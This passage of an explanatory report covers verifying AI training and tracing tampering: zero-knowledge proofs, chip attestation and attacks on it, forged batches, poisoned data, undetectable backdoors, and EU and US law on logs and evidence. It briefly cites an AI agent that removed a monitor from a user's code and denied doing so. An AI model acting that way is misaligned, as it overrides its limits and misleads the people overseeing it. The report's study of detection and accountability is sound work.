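3. It produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy every equation.
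4. The regulator checks the proof, which takes far less work than repeating the training.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w × x for a loan with a single input, x. If the correct answer is y and the learning rate is 0.1, a training step becomes four equations, for the prediction p, the error r, the gradient g and the new weight w′:

p = w × x

r = p − y

g = 2 × r × x

w′ = w − 0.1 × g

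With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5, the new weight is 2.6. If the developer secretly changed y to 1, training would produce a weight of 1, which cannot satisfy the equations when y is the committed value of 5.

A real training step involves a huge number of equations. Checking them one at a time would be slow and would expose the data, so proof systems combine them. Put simply, the developer turns the equations into two polynomials that match only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The developer must commit to the polynomials before learning which of q possible points the regulator has picked at random. A false claim therefore passes with a probability of at most d/q, which is less than 1 in 10⁶⁹ for a degree of one million and 2²⁵⁰ possible points.

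Some operations in a language model, such as exponentials, do not reduce to a few additions and multiplications. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles these with public tables of 65,536 entries each. The developer proves that every value it used appears in the right table.

Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the developer cannot leave a step out. It also cannot blame a mismatch on reproduction error, because the arithmetic in these proofs is exact.

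### The largest models so far

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called Kaizen on an image classifier with 10 million weights. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) presented a system for recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads text one piece at a time. Liao and colleagues worked with much larger language models, but proved only fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves most of the weights fixed. The table estimates how long each system would take for a run of 10,000 steps, as in the earlier example of the 50,000 loans.

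| System | Model | Time to prove one step | Time for 10,000 steps | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million weights | 15 minutes | 104 days | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 0.13 seconds for the whole run |
| zkLoRA | 13 billion weights, mostly fixed | 249 seconds, plus 554 to compute commitments | 93 days | 233 MB of commitments per step | 3.7 seconds per step |
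| SUMMER | 12 million weights | 70 seconds | 8 days | 165 kB for the whole run | 0.02 seconds for the whole run |

Each step in the zkLoRA test used a single training example, so 93 days on one graphics card would cover only 10,000 examples. The commitments would take up about 2,300 gigabytes, and the regulator would need ten hours to check them. Kaizen and SUMMER avoid this by folding each step's proof into the one before. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that developers can also fold proofs of fine-tuning.

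Speeds differ a lot between designs. *zkDL* (2023) reported proofs that took less than a second per training step for a network about as large as Kaizen's, but checking them takes longer as the amount of committed data grows. If the regulator is allowed to see the data, having a trusted auditor repeat the training would take less computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reported about 6 seconds per step for this approach in its own tests.

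The lender may be better placed than an AI company to use these proofs, because credit scores often come from logistic regression, a simple method with one weight per input. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* cites an earlier system by Sanjam Garg and colleagues that trained such a model on about 262,000 records with 1,024 inputs each. One pass through the data took 72 seconds, including the proof, which was 350 megabytes. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Garg's code on their own hardware and got slower results. The proof took ten minutes and the commitments took another hour. That is still manageable for a model the lender retrains a few times a year.

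Liang and colleagues consider that proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation to be practical, so their system has the developer prove only how the finished model scores on test questions. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the questions, and so cannot tune the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the researchers estimate that a proof covering 512 tokens would take 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. They added up these times from separate tests of the main operations on made-up numbers, and did not time a complete proof.

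A regulator could use such a proof to compare how a model treats two districts without seeing its weights. The proof would not show what caused any difference, and it would not reveal a backdoor unless one of the questions put to the model contained the trigger.

### How far this is from the most advanced models

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, about 40,000 times as many as Kaizen's classifier, and Meta trained it on 16,384 graphics cards. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate by Mauricio Baker and colleagues that proving a run of this kind would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, proving two months of training would take more than 80,000 years on the same machines.

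Existing proof systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one a developer would normally run. They use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas graphics cards round numbers as they work.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could overcome both problems. The developer's machines would publish hashes of their intermediate results during training, and a device on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic between machines. Without the device, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. The auditor would later choose training steps at random, then choose some of the numbers computed in those steps at random. The developer would have to prove only that those numbers were computed correctly, including the rounding.

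This makes the proof practical but turns it back into a spot check. An auditor who checks 4,605 entries is almost certain to catch a change that affects 1% of all entries, but would miss a change to one entry in a million about 99.5% of the time.

The design, which nobody has built, would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because it forces the cards to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. They say the riskiest is a proof of *backpropagation* (the calculation of gradients) for a model with at least a million weights, which they state nobody has demonstrated. Kaizen demonstrated such a proof for a model with ten million weights, so the claim is wrong as written, though it may be true of proofs that cover the cards' own rounding. The design also leaves out reinforcement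 learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token, both now common among the most advanced systems.

### Who chooses the batches?

A developer can sometimes cheat even when it provides a complete proof. Suppose the regulator orders it to remove the 400 mislabelled loans and retrain. The developer commits to the other 49,600 loans and, as in data forging, finds substitutes among them for the batches that contained mislabelled loans. The proof passes because the developer actually trains on these substitutes, but the new model behaves much like the old one.

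*zkUnlearner* offers two remedies for this kind of forging. One is to choose the batches with a *verifiable random function*, whose results nobody can predict or steer but anyone can check afterwards. A developer who cannot choose the batches would rarely get one that suits the forgery.

That fails if the dataset contains a near-copy of a removed record, because any batch containing the copy has nearly the same effect. The second remedy is to make the developer prove how similar the effect of each record in a batch is to that of the removed one, and to flag any that are too similar. Loans from one district may resemble each other for innocent reasons, so a flag would justify questioning the developer but would not be enough to accuse them of tampering.

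*zkUnlearner* assumes that the developer wants a good model and cheats only to keep useful data, but random batches would also hinder a saboteur.

The system could also help an investigator show what caused the harm. It attaches a hidden table of ones and zeros to the committed data, and a zero excludes a record, or part of one, from training. The lender could privately tell the developer which 400 loans to exclude. The developer could then prove to the regulator that it had retrained on everything else, without revealing which loans it left out. If the new model no longer made the extra rejections, the regulator would have evidence that those loans had caused them, without having seen any of the loans.

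### Statements signed by a chip

Attestation avoids the heavy mathematics by relying on an *enclave*, a protected area of memory that other programs, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. When a program starts in an enclave, the processor computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the chipmaker has certified. The regulator compares this hash with that of a training program it has already read. If the program also hashes the data it loads and the model it saves, one signed statement can link the code, the data and the model.

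*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system of this kind for organisations that want to train a model together without showing each other their data. Each organisation, such as a bank, encrypts its records and sends the key to the enclave only after checking the attestation. The enclave rejects any record that lacks a registered participant's authentication code, which keeps out records that an intruder adds during the upload.

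CalTrain also helps investigators trace a model's bad decisions to training examples and the people who contributed them. After training, it runs every example through the finished model to produce a *fingerprint*, a list of numbers that nobody can turn back into the original record, and stores it with the contributor's name. When the model makes a harmful decision, an investigator looks for training examples with similar fingerprints and asks their contributors for the originals. Gu and colleagues tested this with a published set of poisoned data and correctly identified the poisoned and mislabelled examples and the participants who supplied them.

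UTrace could identify a bank but not show it a bad record. CalTrain can identify the record, but the bank must still hand over the original, and Gu and colleagues assume that participants will cooperate. Like CodeTracer, CalTrain relies on resemblance, which does not establish causation.

In 2018, Intel's enclaves had 128 megabytes of protected memory and could not use graphics cards, so CalTrain kept only the first layers of the network inside and ran the rest outside. That was enough to keep the data private, but whoever ran the server could apparently have tampered with the later layers without the enclave detecting it. Gu and colleagues also had not implemented attestation because of Intel's licensing rules, so their prototype assumed that it had already taken place.

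Newer hardware has removed much of this limit. NVIDIA's H100 graphics card has a confidential mode in which it encrypts its traffic with the processor and signs its own attestation. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that this mode slowed language models by less than 7% on typical questions. The slowdown could be greater when training on thousands of cards, because the cards constantly exchange data that they would have to encrypt.

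Recent research has focused on what the signed statements should cover. Laminator, a system that Vasisht Duddu and colleagues presented in 2024, signs individual claims about a model, such as which dataset it was trained on or how accurately it performed on a test. A regulator can use these claims to check a developer's published documentation. Atlas, which researchers at Intel described in 2025, covers more of a model's life cycle. It combines signed records of each stage with a tamper-evident log and attestations from the machines that did the work.

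### When the suspect owns the machine

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chipmaker and in the security of its chips. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. Gu and colleagues mention two attacks from 2018, Foreshadow and SgxPectre, and assume that updates have dealt with them.

Physical attacks are harder to fix with an update. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which someone attaches a device between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and showed that the attack could also undermine attestations from NVIDIA's confidential graphics cards. Two similar attacks on older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, had become public a few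 weeks earlier. Intel and AMD do not design their processors to withstand such physical attacks.

A company that rents a cloud server can reasonably hope that the data centre's guards will keep attackers away from the machine. A regulator checking a developer has less protection, because the developer may own the server and have months of unsupervised access to it. If the developer stole the server's signing key, it could produce a validly signed statement about training that never happened. The regulator could require the developer to train in a data centre run by someone else, but would then have to trust that operator.

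A stolen key also gives people a new excuse. If an attestation shows that a developer trained on the 400 bad loans, the developer can claim that someone forged the attestation, which would have sounded far-fetched before these attacks.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that only a handful of companies make the necessary chips, so states that distrust each other might not accept a statement that depends on one country's manufacturer. The researchers estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

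### What a valid proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof or an attestation, like an honest training log, would be valid even if the clerk had changed the 400 labels before the lender sent the file to the developer. But if the lender publishes its own commitment to the file before sending it, the developer can prove that it trained only on records from that file. Investigators can then rule out the developer as the source of the false labels and concentrate on the lender's staff. They still need the lender's access logs to find the clerk's account, and other evidence to show what she intended.

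A malicious instruction in the training code also passes if the developer declares it. Somebody therefore has to read the code, which the developer may want to keep secret. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, because the regulator needs the procedure to check the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the model's architecture and other details of the procedure private. This protects trade secrets, but a regulator who learned that the developer had followed its plan could not check the plan for anything suspicious.

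Neither method covers what happens after training unless the lender extends it to the live system. An employee could later raise the threshold or swap the model, so the lender would still need its ordinary deployment records.

| | Tamper-evident logging | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Mostly storage and staff time | Small in tests of recent hardware, though less certain for very large training runs | Minutes or hours for simple models, days or months for small neural networks, out of reach for the largest |
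| Whom an outsider must trust | The people and systems that write the entries, and the witnesses who hold the hashes | The chipmaker, and anyone who can physically reach the server | Nobody at the developer, if the cryptography is sound and the proof software has no faults |
| What an outsider has to see | Often the data itself | The code, hashes and a signed statement | The procedure, commitments and a proof |
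| Readiness | In use now | Suitable chips are on sale, but systems for attesting training are mostly prototypes | Research prototypes |

Attestation is probably the better choice today for a developer that trains large models, as long as someone else controls the servers. A zero-knowledge proof suits a small credit model whose data the regulator is not allowed to see. In both cases, the lender should first log who edits its labels.

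## What does the law require to be recorded, and what follows if it is not?

Whether the lender must log who edits its labels depends on where it operates. Some rules require an organisation to keep records, others require it to hand them over to a regulator or to an opponent in court, and others govern what a court may assume when a record is missing. A lender that keeps every log but refuses to show them to an applicant who sues has met its duty to keep records, but may still lose the case because of the refusal.

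### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes heavy requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires such a system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system becomes dangerous or undergoes a substantial modification, and help them monitor it in use.

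Article 19 requires the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the *deployer*, which uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Regulated financial institutions store them with the records that financial services law already requires. A lender that trains its own model is both provider and deployer. If it ignores these duties, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

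These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone uses, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties.

Even then, the logs probably would not have to cover training. Article 12 has no detailed list of minimum log contents for credit scoring. It has one only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. That list includes the start and end of each use and the names of the people who checked the results, but nothing about how the model was made.

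The reference to substantial modifications leaves only limited room for a broader reading, because the Act defines these as changes the provider did not foresee when it first assessed the system. A lender that retrains its model every March has presumably foreseen the retraining, so a clerk could slip 400 false labels into an update that needs no special entry.

aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects Article 12 with tracking experiments and data versions, so that investigators can work back from a fault to the training data. That is good advice, though the article does not clearly require it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs are inadequate even for a system in use. They contain inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but miss failures in how people delegate work or supervise it. At the lender, a log of this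 kind would show that a new model went live on 9 March and began rejecting the district. It would not show who changed the labels on 2 March, or whether the loan officer read the files before she signed the rejections.

The Act's separate rules on technical documentation come closer, because they require a provider to describe its training data, including where the data came from and how people labelled it, and to keep the description for ten years. But the provider writes this description itself, and the employee who writes it cannot include an edit that someone hid from her.

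Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner if someone has died. These incidents can include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so the lender might have to report rejections that discriminated against an ethnic group. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

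The lender's first steps in April would have complied with this rule, because it copied the live system and sent the district's applications to human reviewers. If the lender had replaced the model with a retrained one on the first morning without telling the authorities, it would probably have broken the rule, even if it only wanted to stop the harm.

The postponement affects Article 73 less directly. The Act's general starting date is still August 2026, according to a timeline from the privacy think tank FPF (2026). But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply, so a credit provider probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

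### When missing evidence counts against a manufacturer

A fine under the AI Act does not compensate anyone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products, including software, without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

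The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. In five situations, the court presumes part of her case unless the defendant proves otherwise.

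| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
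| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption helps most with causation. A claimant who cannot afford to retrain a model may still win if she shows that causation is likely.

The presumption about undisclosed evidence works less well against a company that never kept a log than against one that hides it, because a log that never existed was never at the defendant's disposal. German courts will be able to make a defendant compile or sort information it already has, but a defendant that never recorded access has nothing from which to compile an access log.

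The presumption about safety rules partly fills this gap. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. Once Article 12 applies, a claimant could argue on that basis that a high-risk system without logging was defective. The argument is weaker if the system made logs and the company's staff let them expire after six months.

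Tampering is a poor defence under the directive. Suppose an employee of a carmaker poisons the training data of a driver-assistance model, and a car with the updated model hits a cyclist. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not when the defect comes from software under its control, including updates. A third party's role in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability either. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), a manufacturer still owes the full amount if a hacker exploited a flaw.

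The carmaker has one defence that might work, which is that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the employee had planted one of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, the carmaker could argue that no feasible test would have found it. The cyclist's lawyers might answer that better access records would have exposed the person planting it. No court has yet had to decide this, and member states may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product.

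### Where Europe's rules stop short of the lender

The lender's rejected applicants could hardly use the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Being refused a loan is a purely financial loss, which an applicant could recover only if it resulted from one of these kinds of damage.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have suited the applicants better. It would have let courts in ordinary fault-based claims order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a defendant who disobeyed the order had breached its duty of care. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid wider concerns about overregulation.

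That leaves discrimination law, which already shifts the burden of proof. If most of the district's residents belong to an ethnic minority, the figures may be enough for a court to presume discrimination, and the lender must then prove otherwise. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to give any information could be one of the facts behind such a presumption. A lender that refuses to explain a jump from 30% to 45% could face the same inference. Proving that it meant no harm would not be enough, because indirect discrimination does not require intent.

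The Product Liability Directive also depends on each country passing its own law. By June 2026, ten member states had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted a law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Five days before the December deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had said it would be on time, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

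Germany's law, published on 27 October 2026, goes further than the directive on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers, software companies and regulators. A third party may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and its failure to disclose does not create a presumption against the defendant. The court can also appoint an expert to judge which source code or training data needs to stay confidential, and can let the other side's lawyers, but not their clients, see the material.

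The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises a parliamentary hearing in April at which German experts disagreed about how much disclosure was desirable. Julian Kulaga of the German chambers of commerce warned that the draft law protected trade secrets too weakly and could make products more expensive. Felix Methmann of the federal consumer association wanted claimants to get the evidence before they sued. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little need for that, because a company that expects a disclosure order has reason to show its evidence early if doing so would discourage a hopeless claim. His argument applies only to companies with good records, since a company whose logs are damaging or missing would rather wait to see whether anyone sues.

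Britain may follow the EU in part. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its consultation runs until January 2027, so the proposal is far from becoming law.

### Lost evidence in American courts

American civil cases include a stage called *discovery*, in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what happens when electronic evidence is missing. A judge works through these questions:

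1. Should the party have preserved the information because it was already in a lawsuit or could reasonably expect one?
2. Did the party lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is there no other way to restore or replace the information?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case, or did the party intend to keep the evidence from it?

If any of the first three answers is no, the rule provides no remedy. If all three are yes and the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair that harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before presuming that it was unfavourable, telling the jury to do so, or ending the case. The judge in *WeRide* ended the case, the harshest of these sanctions.

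Before 2015, some federal courts let a jury infer that evidence a party had lost through negligence was unfavourable to that party. The committee that rewrote the rule objected that such evidence could have favoured either side. The objection is sound for careless organisations, because the absence of their logs is weak evidence of who did what. But a party seeking the inference must now prove intent, and the lost record might have contained that proof.

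Suppose the lender keeps access logs for 30 days. The log from 2 March expires on 1 April, before the newspaper story, when nobody at the lender expects a lawsuit. The applicants then have no remedy under Rule 37(e). If the lender keeps logs for 60 days, the same entry expires on 1 May. By then the lender has read the story and should have stopped the deletion script, so a judge could order measures to make up for the loss. The judge could not order a presumption against the lender unless someone let the log expire on purpose.

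If an administrator deleted the log to hide his own tampering, the lender might be his victim as well as the applicants' opponent in court. A judge would have to decide whether to treat his intent as the lender's. Courts often hold employers responsible for evidence their staff destroy, but the case for doing so is unusually weak when the employee was deceiving the employer.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

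The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI shows how long a dispute over an AI company's logs can last. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's *output logs*, the records of its answers, to see how often it reproduced their articles. Nobody in the case alleges that a model was tampered with, but the same kind of log would show when a model's behaviour changed.

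In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs, and asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete, according to Wang's *Order* (2025). On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep, from then on, all output logs it would otherwise delete. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June over OpenAI's objection. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

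Stein's inference matters because selective deletion distorts the surviving record. Suppose users delete a tenth of their chats, and 3% of the deleted chats contain copied articles, compared with 1% of the rest. The true rate is 1.2%, but the surviving chats would show only 1%. An analyst who deletes only the conversations in which she tested her tampering distorts the record in the same way.

The preservation order ended in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI held tens of billions of logs, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang counted the reduction to 20 million as one of the safeguards for users' privacy. Her order also covered chats that seemed irrelevant,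 because they might bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

A sample that large is good for measuring something common, but could easily miss something rare. If one chat in a billion set off a backdoor, 20 billion chats would contain about 20 examples, but 20 million would have only about a 2% chance of containing any.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. The publishers can use these logs to see how ChatGPT behaved before the filter, much as the lender used its saved versions to date the extra rejections. Wang put off a decision on sanctions.

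The publishers asked for sanctions again in July. In their brief, they accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also allege that it already had searchable collections of anonymised chats and, by misdescribing them, forced the publishers to accept a sample of 20 million chats. Their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers rely partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier claims.

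OpenAI replied in August that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misrepresented what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The requested sanctions could stop it from relying on the 20 million chats. The court does not appear to have ruled on them, and in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

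If the publishers win their motion, they may gain an advantage at trial and recover legal costs, but they would not learn what the deleted chats contained. A sanction against OpenAI also would not necessarily establish which employees knew what the company could search.

### State laws for the most advanced models

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply only to developers of the most advanced models, so neither covers the lender's credit model. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

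SB 53 covers little of the tampering that investigators find hardest to trace. An unauthorised change to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that found a secret loyalty before it hurt anyone might not have to report it on that ground. A change to a system prompt, like the one to Grok in May 2025, does not alter the weights, so that provision does not cover it. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also be a critical safety incident, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agent, which removed a monitor from a user's code and denied it, would meet that risk condition.

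SB 53 does not require independent audits, although large developers must publish how they use outside experts to assess catastrophic risks. Its whistleblower protection may be more useful for proving who did something, because an employee can describe what a manager said in a meeting, which no log contains. The protection covers employees who work on critical safety risks and report serious dangers or breaches of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The lender's clerk has no such protection under SB 53, though other employment laws may help her.

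### Who could get the lender's records

If the lender is American, it must keep consumer loan applications, and the information it used to judge them, for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. This rule preserves much of the model's input, but not necessarily the old training file. The table shows what people outside the lender could obtain in practice.

| Record | Who could obtain it | What a court could infer if it is missing |
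|---|---|---|
| Log of each decision and the model version | EU regulators once the logging rules apply; applicants who sue, if the court allows it | In the EU, a refusal to explain the rejections may support a presumption of discrimination |
| Training file from before 2 March | American applicants through discovery, if a copy survives | That it was unfavourable to the lender, but only if the lender destroyed it to deprive them of it |
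| Access log for the labels | The lender's investigator; American applicants through discovery | Perhaps something against the lender, on the same condition, but not which employee changed the labels |
| An outside developer's training record | American applicants through a subpoena; German claimants in a product case | In Germany, no presumption against the defendant if the developer is a third party and refuses |

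An applicant could therefore win compensation while the lender still suspects 12 people. A good argument for this is that the lender decides what to log, so making it pay when logs are missing gives it a reason to keep them. Unlike a rejected applicant, it can also spread the cost through insurance. And applicants do not have to identify a culprit first, which makes it less tempting to blame whichever junior employee is most convenient.

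This helps victims considerably. If each finding is again independently 80% likely, a victim who has to prove only the change and the harm it caused has a 64% chance of being right, compared with 41% for all four findings. A 64% chance would satisfy a civil court even if it tested the two findings together.

The strongest objection is that an organisation can pay to keep the culprit's name out of court. Suppose the training record of a medical AI system is missing, but the company has a hidden copy showing that an executive ordered the tampering. If a patient claims €50,000, the company can refuse to disclose the copy, accept the presumption that its product was defective, and pay the claim. The case may end before anyone asks who made the change. A regulator or prosecutor could still demand the record, but might never learn that it existed.

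An honest company may also have to pay for sabotage it could not reasonably have stopped, while the saboteur loses nothing. The directive lets a company that has paid recover money from other liable businesses. The company would have to use national law to recover money from its own employee, and prove what the employee did, as ByteDance is trying to do with its former intern. A company that lost the first case because of poor records may be unable to prove this for the same reason.

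Heavier duties can also intrude on outsiders. Wang's order, for example, made OpenAI keep chats that users had asked it to delete. A duty to log edits to training data would be much less intrusive, because it would mostly cover what staff do at work.

A prosecutor cannot use any presumption a civil court makes about the lender to convict the clerk. The prosecutor would have to prove her part in the wrongdoing separately, beyond reasonable doubt, and her lawyer would point out that the lender's missing access log might have cleared her.
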